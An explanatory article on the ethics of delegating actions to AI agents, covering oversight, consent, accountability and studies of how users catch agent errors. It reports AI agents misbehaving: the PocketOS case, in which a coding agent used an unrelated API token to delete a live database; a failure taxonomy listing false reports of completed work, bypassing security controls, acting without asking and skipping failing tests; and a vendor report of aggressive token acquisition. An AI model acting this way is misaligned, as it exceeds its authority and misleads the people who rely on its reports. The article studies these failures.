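# The ethics of delegating actions to AI agents: over-reliance, accountability and consent

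## What changes when a model can act as well as answer?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools and has some choice over how to do so. A tool call is a single request by the model to an outside system, such as a request to run a command, send an email or make a payment. Programmers were the first large group to use agents, mostly to write and run code. By late 2026 companies were also selling agents as personal assistants that manage a person's mail, calendar and shopping.

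Delegating a task to an AI agent means giving it authority to act on one's behalf, with some discretion over the steps. The ethics of delegation covers whether people can supervise what they have handed over, what counts as agreeing to an action, who answers and pays for harm, and what people who never chose to deal with an agent can expect. Much of the subject is old, because people have long delegated tasks to secretaries, lawyers and travel agents. But those delegates could be blamed, sued or dismissed, whereas an AI agent has no money or legal standing of its own.

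### How an agent works

A chatbot shows a language model's text to a person and stops there. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues of how people use OpenAI's coding agent Codex, contrasts this with tools that take a multi-step task from a user and then inspect files, run commands and create or change documents without further instruction.

A model that can act works in a loop. The user states a goal. The model writes a plan, or just a first step, and then a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and the details to fill in, in a format that software can read. A program around the model carries out the call and adds the result to the text the model is working from. The model uses that result to write its next step, and the loop repeats until the model writes a closing message instead of another tool call or the program stops it. If a search for Tuesday flights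 finds nothing, the model may search for Wednesday flights next, even though nobody programmed that step in advance.

The surrounding program also controls permissions. Every tool call passes through it, so a developer or user can set it to allow some calls immediately, block others, and hold others until a person approves them. A permission prompt is a message in which the agent asks the user to approve one action before taking it. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, ask before changing a password, permanently deleting data or installing software, and users can add their own rules about what a dot may do and when it must ask.

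Two products built on the same model can differ greatly in how much they leave to the machine. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) distinguish agency from autonomy, which people often confuse. They define agency as the capacity to carry out intentional actions, which grows with the tools an agent has, and autonomy as how far the developer has designed the agent to run without the user. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background has low agency and high autonomy, while one that has dozens of tools but keeps stopping for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. A user who is nervous about an agent with a credit card can therefore either take away the card or require a prompt before each payment.

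Neither remedy gives the agent information about what the user wants. The scope of the delegation is the set of actions she meant to authorise, which may be much narrower than the set the agent is technically able to take.

### Booking a flight

Suppose a user has a meeting in another city next month and types: "Find and book a cheap flight and tell my colleagues." Her agent can read her calendar, use a web browser, pay with a saved card and send mail from her work account. One way the task could run:

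| What the agent does | What the user left open | What changes outside | Can anyone undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Reads her calendar for the dates | Whether to arrive the night before | The company running the model receives her calendar entries | Only the company can delete them |
| 2. Searches travel sites | Which sites and airports, and whether a bag counts towards the price | Almost nothing; the sites log a search | No need |
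| 3. Picks a $94 fare with no refund over a $131 fare with one | What "cheap" means | Nothing yet | Yes, until payment |
| 4. Enters her name, birth date and passport number and accepts the airline's terms | Whether to share these details and agree to terms she has not read | The airline stores her data and holds a seat | The hold lapses; the airline still has the data |
| 5. Pays with the saved card | Whether to ask her first | Money moves and the airline issues a ticket | Only on the fare's terms, which here give no refund |
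| 6. Emails nine people | Who counts as a colleague, and how much of the itinerary they need | Nine inboxes hold the message | No; a second email can only correct the first |
| 7. Writes "Booked, and I've told the team" | Which of the earlier choices to mention | Nothing | She can ask for more |

Her ten-word instruction leaves the agent a choice in every row. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, call this unavoidable because people delegate in short, high-level instructions, so the agent has to interpret the request, choose the actions and decide how to report them. Leaving these choices to the agent is also the reason to delegate. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that a driverless taxi would be useless to the public if the passenger had to specify every action on the way. The passenger names a destination and the car works out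 the rest, which leaves the passenger with less control.

Usage records from coding give some idea of how much people leave for an agent to decide. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, what counts as finished) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). Each user prompt set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. These figures come from a model's reading of transcripts and exclude sessions that ran without a person present, where the agent's share would presumably be higher. Booking a flight is a different kind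 of work, but the split looks similar when someone decides to fly and leaves nearly every other decision to the agent.

The last column of the table matters as much as the second. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists reversibility among the features of a task that should govern how someone delegates it. The paper calls for tighter limits on irreversible actions, such as sending an email to an outsider, making a financial trade or deleting a database, than on reversible ones, such as drafting an email. In the flight example, a wrong choice in row 3 costs nothing until row 5, when it costs $94. An agent that runs straight from row 3 to row 5 gives the user no chance to catch the mistake before paying for it.

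Some effects are also hard to see afterwards. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a coding agent runs a command or reads a file, it can delete data or expose secrets without leaving any trace in the finished code. Similarly, in row 4, the traveller's ticket looks the same whether or not the agent gave the airline more personal data than it needed.

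A chatbot given the same request lists three flights and drafts a note to the team. If it has misread the date, nothing is booked until the user goes to the airline's site, types in her card number and presses the button. She may well miss the mistake, since people often act on bad advice. But she carries out the steps in rows 4 to 6 herself, so she has a chance to catch it, and it is clear afterwards who booked the flight. With an agent, a mistake in the model's text can lead to a purchase without any further action by a person.

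### The people around an agent

Four parties recur in disputes over what an agent has done. The user is the person who delegates the task. The developer builds the model or the agent product, and a different company may build each. The deployer is the organisation that uses an agent in its own business or service. If the traveller's employer runs an agent as its travel desk, the employer is the deployer, but someone who subscribes to an assistant privately has no separate deployer. Third parties are those affected by an agent's action who did not build, deploy or instruct it. Here they include the airline and the nine people who received the email.

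When a model can act for a user, the developer's interests can diverge from the user's. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when its personal agent, Muse, helps them complete a sale, as Osmonbekov reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026). A developer paid this way earns money when the agent buys something, even if the user would have been better off waiting a week. Human travel agents on commission have the same conflict of interest, but their customers have had more time to get used to it.

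Products differ in how much the user takes part. Feng and colleagues describe five user roles, in order of increasing agent autonomy. They illustrate the roles by giving one imaginary agent the same research request five times, keeping the model and tools the same and changing only the user's part. For the flight example, the roles are roughly as follows.

As an operator, the user plans and books the trip herself, and the agent suggests a search or summarises fare rules when she asks. As a collaborator, she shares the work with the agent, editing its plan and settling the dates while it compares prices, and she can take over the browser at any moment. As a consultant, she leaves planning and execution to the agent, which asks for her preferences as it goes. She can pause it and request changes, but may not be able to take over. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck,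 needs a password, or needs her approval for an action such as the payment. As an observer, she can only read a log and press an emergency off-switch, so she learns about the $94 after the agent has spent it.

The user's shift from consultant to approver is easy to miss, but it matters for consent. When booking a flight, an agent asks a consultant what she wants, whereas it asks an approver to accept or reject a flight it has already picked. According to Forlini, dots work through whatever apps the user has connected and contact her only when something needs her review or attention, which puts them close to the approver level.

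The roles describe product designs better than people's habits. When Wu and colleagues tried them in a pilot survey, developers found the five options difficult and slow to interpret, and the researchers replaced them with a simple scale running from close supervision to independent work. The options may have been hard to interpret partly because one person can hold several roles within a single task. The traveller might be an approver for the payment but an observer for the email because she never thought to restrict her mail account.

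### Seven terms that come apart

Suppose the agent relied on an out-of-date calendar entry and booked a flight that lands the evening after the meeting. The fare is lost, and one of the nine "colleagues" is a client who was not supposed to know about the trip.

Oversight means monitoring an agent's actions and being able to stop, correct or reverse them. A user who can watch every step but cannot halt a payment lacks oversight, and so does a user who has a stop button but is asleep while the agent acts.

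Over-reliance is accepting an agent's work or judgement more readily than its reliability warrants. Suppose a user asks an agent to make a booking, reads "Booked" and never opens the confirmation. She is over-relying on the agent if it gets the date wrong once in twenty bookings, but if it errs once in a hundred thousand, skipping the check is probably a sensible use of her time. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when available evidence shows it is wrong. It is narrower than over-reliance, which does not require contrary evidence. The user would show automation bias if she accepted the agent's date while an email open on her screen gave the correct one.

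Consent is agreement that makes it permissible for someone to do what they otherwise could not, such as spend her money. She must know what she is agreeing to, be free to refuse, and agree to the specific action. A prompt that says only "Complete purchase?" doesn't tell her enough if it leaves out the date and the lack of a refund. She is free to refuse only if the consequences would be bearable, which is doubtful if her employer requires staff to use the agent and tracks their time. Her request for "a cheap flight" does not settle whether she agreed to this one, and "tell my colleagues" was never agreement to tell a client. Clicking a button can record consent, but whether it usually does depends partly on how closely people read the prompts.

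The remaining three terms concern what happens after an act. A person is morally responsible for an act or outcome if it is fitting to blame or praise her for it. Philosophers commonly tie this to control and knowledge, that is, whether she could have prevented it and whether she knew, or should have known, that it might happen. Accountability is an obligation to explain an act and face consequences for it. Liability is a legal duty to bear or compensate a loss.

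Accountability, cost and blame can fall on different people. The traveller may have to explain the missed meeting to her manager, and so be accountable, even if no reasonable person would have caught the error. Her employer may have to pay the $94 without anyone thinking it did wrong. A developer that released its agent knowing it confused old and new calendar entries might deserve most of the blame, while its contract leaves the cost with the customer. The harm may also seem to call for blame when no person meets the conditions for it, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

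### How common delegation is

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Fewer use it regularly. A few weeks after launch, about 3 million people were giving it at least one prompt a week, according to internal data reported in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. OpenAI's Codex and ChatGPT Work, its agent for office tasks, together had 10 million weekly users in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). By the end of September they had passed 35 million, according to Sina's Chinese-language report *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). On December 2 OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers worldwide. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people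 in ChatGPT* include detecting a $300 price drop on a television the user bought and starting a refund request once she approves.

Company counts of weekly users do not show how much people delegate to agents, because someone who asked one question counts the same as someone who gave the agent a bank card. Surveys help a little. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a survey of 7,675 people which found that 8% of American adults, or something like 20 million people, use agentic AI. Use is much higher among programmers. Wu and colleagues cite a large 2025 survey in which 31% of developers used agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 that put the share at 59%. Most of the evidence about how people supervise agents therefore comes from programmers, who can run tests and go back to earlier versions, unlike a traveller with a non-refundable ticket.

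## How do agents depart from what they were asked to do?

The traveller who typed "Find and book a cheap flight and tell my colleagues" could have ruled out non-refundable fares and named the people to email. But to leave nothing open, she would have had to foresee everything that might matter, including the out-of-date calendar entry, which she didn't know about. Any instructions she added would also have needed interpreting. If she had written "ask me before doing anything unusual", the agent would have had to work out what she would find unusual. And if the instruction got long enough, writing it would have taken her longer than making the booking herself.

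An agent always has some discretion, so it can finish a task and still wrong the person who set it. If the traveller's agent had booked the right flight but still emailed the client, a test that checked only for a valid booking would have counted this as a success.

### What users complain about

Mittal and colleagues define an agentic delegation failure, the focus of their study, as behaviour that departs from the user's expectations about how the agent should carry out the task. The definition covers an agent that fixes a bug and also rewrites a file the user told it to leave alone, but not one that tries to fix the bug and can't.

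The researchers collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They drafted a list of failure types from 120 posts that described failures, then used a language model to search larger samples for types they had missed, which added six. The final taxonomy has 23 categories in seven groups. A classifier built on a language model then searched the whole collection and found 6,623 separate instances of failure, described in 4,367 posts.

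| Group | Share of instances | What it includes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping and resources | 29.0% | Running on without progress (15.4%); spending far more than the task needs (9.1%); stopping early (4.5%) |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Breaking an explicit instruction (13.0%); departing from an approved or expected plan (11.5%); planning work the user never wanted (1.8%); keeping to a plan that events have overtaken (0.5%) |
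| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | False reports of actions taken (10.3%), of the state of files or services (3.2%), of the agent's own tools (3.1%) or of what a source contains (0.8%) |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Work outside the task (7.5%); consequential actions without asking (4.2%); getting round a security control (1.3%); asking needlessly (1.2%); leaving an assigned role, such as adviser (0.8%); starting or over-empowering further agents (0.6%) |
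| Social norms | 6.8% | Unwarranted certainty (3.6%); giving way to the user against the evidence (1.4%); flattery or excessive apology (1.3%); marking its own work too generously (0.5%) |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Disclosing data to people or tools that should not have it |
| Deceptive optimisation | 1.9% | Passing a check while missing its purpose, such as skipping the failing tests it had to fix |

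Five of these categories, making up 46.5% of the instances, bear most directly on the user's authority: broken instructions, abandoned plans, false reports, work outside the task and consequential actions without asking. If a user wrote "ask before editing" and the agent edited anyway, or if she approved a plan and the agent did something else, she can point to the words it departed from. If it deleted files she had never mentioned, she may have to appeal instead to what a sensible person would have taken her to mean. A false report can hide any of the other failures. One agent reported that it had changed all 15 files, and the user learned only later that it had left one unchanged.

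The percentages are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how often agents fail. People post about what is unusual or infuriating, and most of these communities are about coding or running models at home. When the classifier labelled a failure, it was nearly always right, but it missed about a third of the failures in a hand-checked sample.

Over the 18 months, adherence failures fell from 31% to 21% of instances, while the share for stopping and resources rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models became better at following instructions and people responded by giving them longer jobs. That is plausible, but the shares add up to 100%, so a fall in one group pushes up the others even if those failures are no more common than before.

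Evidence from outside programming is thinner. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing*, studied 221 Reddit posts and interviewed 14 people about agents that operate websites. They too found misread instructions, along with purchases of the wrong item or quantity and messages sent to the wrong person. Tom's Hardware reported, in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, that the agent deleted a year of lecture notes as well as the syllabus.

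### What users remember

In July and August 2026, Mittal and colleagues ran a study with 73 people who used agents often, most of them in software engineering or research. Participants began by describing a time when an agent had let them down. Each then read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 categories. For each one, they said whether they had experienced that kind of failure and rated how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice, and how likely they would be to delegate again.

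People's unprompted recall was a poor guide to what they had experienced. Only 36 of the 73 recalled a specific delegation failure, and their accounts covered 14 categories. After reading the scenarios, however, at least one person recognised each category. The rank correlation between how often people mentioned a category unprompted and how often they had experienced it was −0.06, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. For example, 13 of 16 raters had encountered flattery or excessive apology, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted.

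The Reddit counts were no better, with a correlation of 0.03. Giving in to the user despite contrary evidence makes up 1.4% of the Reddit instances, but 15 of 17 raters had experienced it. The taxonomy is therefore much more useful for identifying possible failures than for ranking how common they are.

Participants also tended to rate more severe failures as harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories). Bypassing a security control scored 4.24 out of 5 for severity, and exposing information scored 4.14. Participants also considered acting without asking and falsely reporting actions both serious and hard to catch. The ratings of how hard failures are to notice are guesses, and it would take experiments to find out whether people catch them in practice. The two ratings may also not be independent, because someone might rate a failure as serious partly because they imagine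 missing it.

Each category had only 14 to 17 raters, so the percentages are imprecise. Five of 17 raters (29%) had seen an agent get round a security control, but the true figure among similar users could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 53%. Only one of 14 reported an exposure of information. Hidden failures also bias the results downward, because a user who didn't know her agent had leaked her data would have answered that this had never happened to her.

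People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than people who had only imagined it, and they were more willing to delegate again. One participant discarded all the agent's changes and redid the fix by hand, but called the failure only slightly serious. Experienced users may have learned to cope. But the study recruited frequent users, so it probably missed people who had given up on agents after a bad failure.

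Participants who had experienced a failure most often proposed changing the instructions. This is a little odd, because so many complaints are about agents breaking instructions they already had. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files and found unfollowed instructions among the causes in 56. Sometimes the model did not follow an instruction that was still in its context. In 28 reports, the program around the model had lost the instruction when condensing a long session, a problem that a better model would not fix by itself.

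In another 76 of the reports, the agent pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. In 50, it had roughly the right goal but went too far. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, but the agent deleted all the project's code.

### Regret after a success

Users can object to what an agent did even when it did the job well. In *Assistant or Actor*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) call this delegation regret. The user accepts that the agent acted competently but regrets that it went beyond what she would have authorised.

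In one study, 20 computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, for five everyday tasks. They asked it to find a payment deadline in a folder, write and send an email to a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule, and check which version of an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, they rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5 and described the most confusing or risky part.

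Students rated the success of the email task at 3.70 on average. Their wish for the agent to ask first averaged 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other tasks. All 20 objected that the agent had sent the message without a preview or a confirmation step, even though sending it was part of the task. One student acknowledged having told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text in case there was something to add or leave out.

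It isn't obvious that the agent overstepped here, since it did what the instruction called for. The students had probably authorised it to send an email they would be happy with, and could not tell whether this was one until they had read it. If so, the wording of a request can cover an action that the person has not yet decided on. A smaller surprise in the scheduling task fits the usual idea of overstepping better. Eight of the 20 remarked that the agent had saved a file to their folder without telling them, although the schedule itself was useful.

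Pochampally and colleagues compared the email task with checking an assignment, which they had designed as the highest-stakes task. Students were far less worried about the assignment, because the agent only gave an answer and the students still decided what to submit. The researchers conclude that high stakes alone do not produce the reaction and that something else about the email did, plausibly that it could not be undone or that it reached another person. They caution that the two tasks differ in too many ways to tell which.

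The email also had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, so some of the discomfort may have been about quality. Asking people for the "most confusing or risky" part encourages them to name a risk, although all 20 named the same one without being told to.

### The PocketOS deletion

The students lost nothing, since they were working with invented documents and a test email account. But PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use to manage bookings and customers, had its live database deleted on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page.

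The founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, within days. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, where changes are tested away from the live system, when it ran into a credential that did not match. It set about fixing the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. To do this it needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for software, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task.

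Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation, deleting the live database and the backups stored with it within nine seconds. The next morning, Crane wrote, customers were arriving to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken its rules. This is weaker evidence than the confession Crane takes it for, because a model asked why it did something will write a plausible answer whether or not that answer describes what produced the action. The deletion request, which Crane and Railway both reproduce, is better evidence.

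Railway replied in a blog post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, in which Abdelwahab wrote that the agent's request carried a valid token and the system had honoured it as it would any other. He agreed that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the older route the agent used had no such delay. Railway has since added one.

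Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, emphasized the customer's role more. In a statement quoted by Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, he described a "rogue customer AI" holding a token with full permissions. He said his team had restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, who confirmed the recovery. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reported that a three-month gap in the data remained, which conflicts with Railway's statement that the customer had all its data back.

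Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented publicly when The Deep Dive published its story. But Anthropic had described the tendency in its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, which recorded an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings". NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes further examples, including unauthorised emails and, in internal use, "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens". Anthropic judged that none of the increases in misaligned behaviour was serious enough to affect its decision to deploy the model.

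Moral blame for the deletion is a separate question from what the agent had authority to do. When considering the agent's authority, it helps to distinguish what Crane instructed, what he meant and what the systems permitted.

He told the agent to do a task in staging, under standing rules. One rule, as the agent quoted it, prohibited destructive "git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and the agent deleted the volume without using it, so on the most literal reading the rule did not apply. But any competent employee would have understood that the rule also covered deleting the volume.

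The systems permitted much more. The agent could read the file containing the token, the token could be used to delete volumes, and Railway's system did not require confirmation before deleting the live database.

Crane clearly wanted the agent to fix a problem in a test environment. He had made the token for managing domains, and he wrote that he did not know it could do anything else and would not have stored it if he had. He had never considered whether the agent might delete the live database, so he had neither allowed nor specifically forbidden it.

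### Permission and scope

Technical permission used to be acceptable evidence that someone had authorised an action. As Abdelwahab explains, Railway's customers had long relied on software that could make a change by presenting a token. The software was usually a script that did the same thing every time, and a person had decided what it would do. An agent chooses its own steps, so a valid token no longer shows that a person chose the action.

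The law of agency governs people who act for others. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) opens with the common-law definition, under which the relationship depends on the principal showing that she assents to another person acting for her, subject to her right to control him. Being able to do something does not amount to having permission to do it. An office cleaner with a master key can open the filing cabinets, but the key does not give the cleaner permission to read the files.

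Narrower permissions would often help. Crane argues that limits have to be built into tokens and the systems that accept them, because a model can disregard a written rule but cannot delete anything with a token that doesn't permit deletion. But Crane and Railway disagree about how narrow a token he could have had. He wrote that every Railway token effectively gave full access. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, and concedes that Railway's set-up process steered people towards the broadest kind. As he describes them, these tokens limit where a holder can act more than what it can do there. If Crane's domains belonged to the live service, a token for managing them would have needed access to the live environment, and might also have allowed its holder to delete the database there.

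Zhong and colleagues point out that the programs around coding agents often check the text of a command, while the user cares about its effect. If the usual command for deleting a file is blocked, an agent can still delete the file with many other commands. Confining an agent to certain folders is more robust, but it can block legitimate work and doesn't protect the files inside those folders.

A better-designed permission system would narrow this gap but not close it. Permissions apply to kinds of action and are usually set in advance, whereas scope depends on what a person is trying to do and on facts that may emerge only during the task. The traveller's agent needed permission to send mail from her account, and the same permission let it write to either a colleague or the client. She could have limited it to addresses inside her company, but that would have stopped it from writing to colleagues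 at partner firms as well as to the client.

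## Do people notice when an agent's finished work is wrong?

Permissions will never prevent every mistake, so someone has to find the rest in the agent's finished work. The traveller can compare the date on the airline's confirmation with her meeting invitation, and a programmer can read the code the agent wrote. This works only if people look in the right place and understand what they find. Psychologists had reasons to doubt that people would do so well before language models existed.

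### Autopilots and prescription alerts

People who monitor a machine tend to watch it less closely the more reliable it is. Researchers call it complacency when people monitor a system less often than the job requires and so miss its failures. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when an automated system was less reliable. But even then, they detected fewer than people doing the task by hand.

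Very reliable systems are especially hard to supervise. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error, and people cannot stay fully attentive for hours while waiting for a rare signal. Someone who is "out of the loop" has handed over a task and lost track of how it is going, so they are badly placed to step in when the machine fails.

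Automation bias leads people to miss problems when the machine raises no alert (omission errors) and to act on its bad advice (commission errors). *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measured both in people using software that warns about mistakes in prescriptions. Correct software reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, but incorrect software increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who had no software.

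In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Practice alone does not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. They also found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. This is a problem for AI agents because much of their appeal is that the user can do something else while they work.

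Still, these findings may not apply directly to AI agents. A pilot has to catch a failure within seconds, while someone reviewing an agent's code or travel booking can often take as long as they like. But an agent's mistakes usually appear in complete, plausible-looking work, with no alert to signal them.

### An experiment with planted flaws

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people review finished work, using a coding agent whose mistakes they had planted. Each of the 36 participants, most of them intermediate Python programmers, did six short tasks in two rounds of three. For each task, they asked the agent to write one function. They could then read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent. The code had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could hand it in, and the researchers warned them that these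 checks covered only basic behaviour.

In each round, one task produced correct code. Another produced code with a visible flaw, which failed the checks and came with a comment pointing out the problem. The third produced code with a silent flaw, which passed the checks. For example, one function was supposed to total the charges and refunds on a gym-style account, but it ignored the refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero balance.

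Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent flaws with a usable result, or 39%. They fixed 10 of 36 in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. The rate also depended heavily on the flaw. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed a scheduling function that merged back-to-back classes into one. The 39% is therefore weak evidence of how often people would catch other mistakes.

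The confidence ratings are more worrying. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where a silent flaw remained. In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 when they left the flaw in and 4.30 when they fixed it, so a manager who asked how sure they were would have learned almost nothing about whether the flaw remained.

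The time participants spent on a task was a better guide to whether they resolved the silent flaw. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of this difference must be time spent repairing the code, so it doesn't show that another five minutes of looking would have found the flaw. Participants also spent a larger share of the successful tasks not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

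More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent flaws. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. If relying on agents weakens programming skill over time, it may also weaken people's ability to check the agents' work.

### Checking without finding anything

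Hardly anyone simply accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond running the required checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Where the attempt ended | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Looked for a plausible problem, but not the one in the code | 5 |
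| Produced evidence of the flaw, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the flaw, but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the flaw after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed the flaw by reading and editing the code | 2 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never looked for a specific problem. One participant ran the checks and some test cases, saw them pass and assumed the code was correct. By contrast, a participant who caught a flaw noticed that the supplied example didn't test whether the function treated upper-case and lower-case letters alike, tested that, and saw the function fail.

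Dissanayake and colleagues use these results to distinguish three senses of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the work. Behavioural oversight is what an observer can see them doing, such as running tests, rereading the requirements or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the flaw.

The distinction is also useful outside programming. If the traveller opens her confirmation and checks that the airline has spelled her name correctly, she is exercising behavioural oversight and may feel that she has been careful, even though the flight lands after the meeting. A company that counts how many outputs its staff have reviewed is also measuring behavioural oversight, and its staff could review every output while missing most of the errors.

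Participants had some sense of when they had been careful. They rated how thoroughly they had checked each task, and the 16 people who caught one silent flaw but missed the other gave an average rating 0.93 points higher for the task where they caught the flaw. The ratings were much less useful for comparing one person with another, because people use the scale differently.

### After a visible failure

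Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said that discovering an invented citation had "snapped me out of it". The experiment gave some support to the idea that a visible failure makes people more alert. Participants caught 50% of silent flaws (12 of 24) in a task straight after a visible failure, but only 9.1% (1 of 11) when a task with correct code came in between.

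This fits the research on complacency and may mean that one success is enough to make people relax, but the 9.1% comes from only six people, and one more catch would have doubled it. The researchers call the evidence suggestive. They also found no overall benefit from seeing a visible failure. Participants caught about 39% of silent flaws before such a failure and 40% after it.

The finding that people improved between rounds is based on more data. After the first round, the researchers showed participants how their three solutions had done. In the second round, people did extra checks about as often as before, but the checks were better targeted, and they recognised the flaw in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. One participant said that failing a task that had seemed to go well made them suspect a trap. Practice may also have helped. Either way, people can get better at spotting flaws within an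 hour or so, although users outside a laboratory are rarely told which mistakes they missed.

People might do better or worse in ordinary work. Two thirds of the tasks in the experiment contained a flaw, and the older research suggests that users will be less watchful if an agent makes mistakes far less often. But nothing important depended on the code, and one participant admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes. People might check more carefully when their own money or job is at risk.

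### Work that looks reasonable

Programmers have trouble spotting errors even when they are pointed to the right line. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to evaluate assertions, which are statements in code about what should be true when the program runs. The programmers' accuracy was 74% on correct assertions and 49% on incorrect ones, and they were about equally confident in both cases. Adding plain-language explanations did not help overall.

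Many everyday tasks don't come with automatic tests. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a web agent that displays its plan, its steps and screenshots of the pages it visits. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In one task, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. Most commonly, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three of the participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

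In the second study, participants reviewed tasks that the agent had already finished. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. A reasonable process is weak evidence of a correct answer, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price. When the researchers displayed the steps as a flowchart, participants identified 39% of the wrong answers. When they displayed a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants identified 65%, though the tasks differed between displays.

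The third study tested an improved version of the list, with links to the supporting evidence. Participants who found an error took about 230 seconds instead of 271. But overall accuracy barely changed, at 77% compared with 73% for the ordinary display. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6.

With 12 people, none of these differences is certain, but the list's green ticks may explain the extra confidence. They appeared beside each requirement that the agent had recorded as complete, even if the record was wrong. A summary built from an agent's own account of its work repeats any false reports in that account, and tidy formatting makes them look more trustworthy. Mittal and colleagues found that users often complained about such false reports.

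### Watching an agent work

A user can also watch an agent work and intervene before it finishes. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied this on websites with dark patterns, which are designs that trick or pressure visitors into choices they might not otherwise make. The researchers built 16 websites, each with a different dark pattern, and asked 22 people to do eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, OpenAI's web agent at the time. They did not mention the manipulation when they assigned the tasks.

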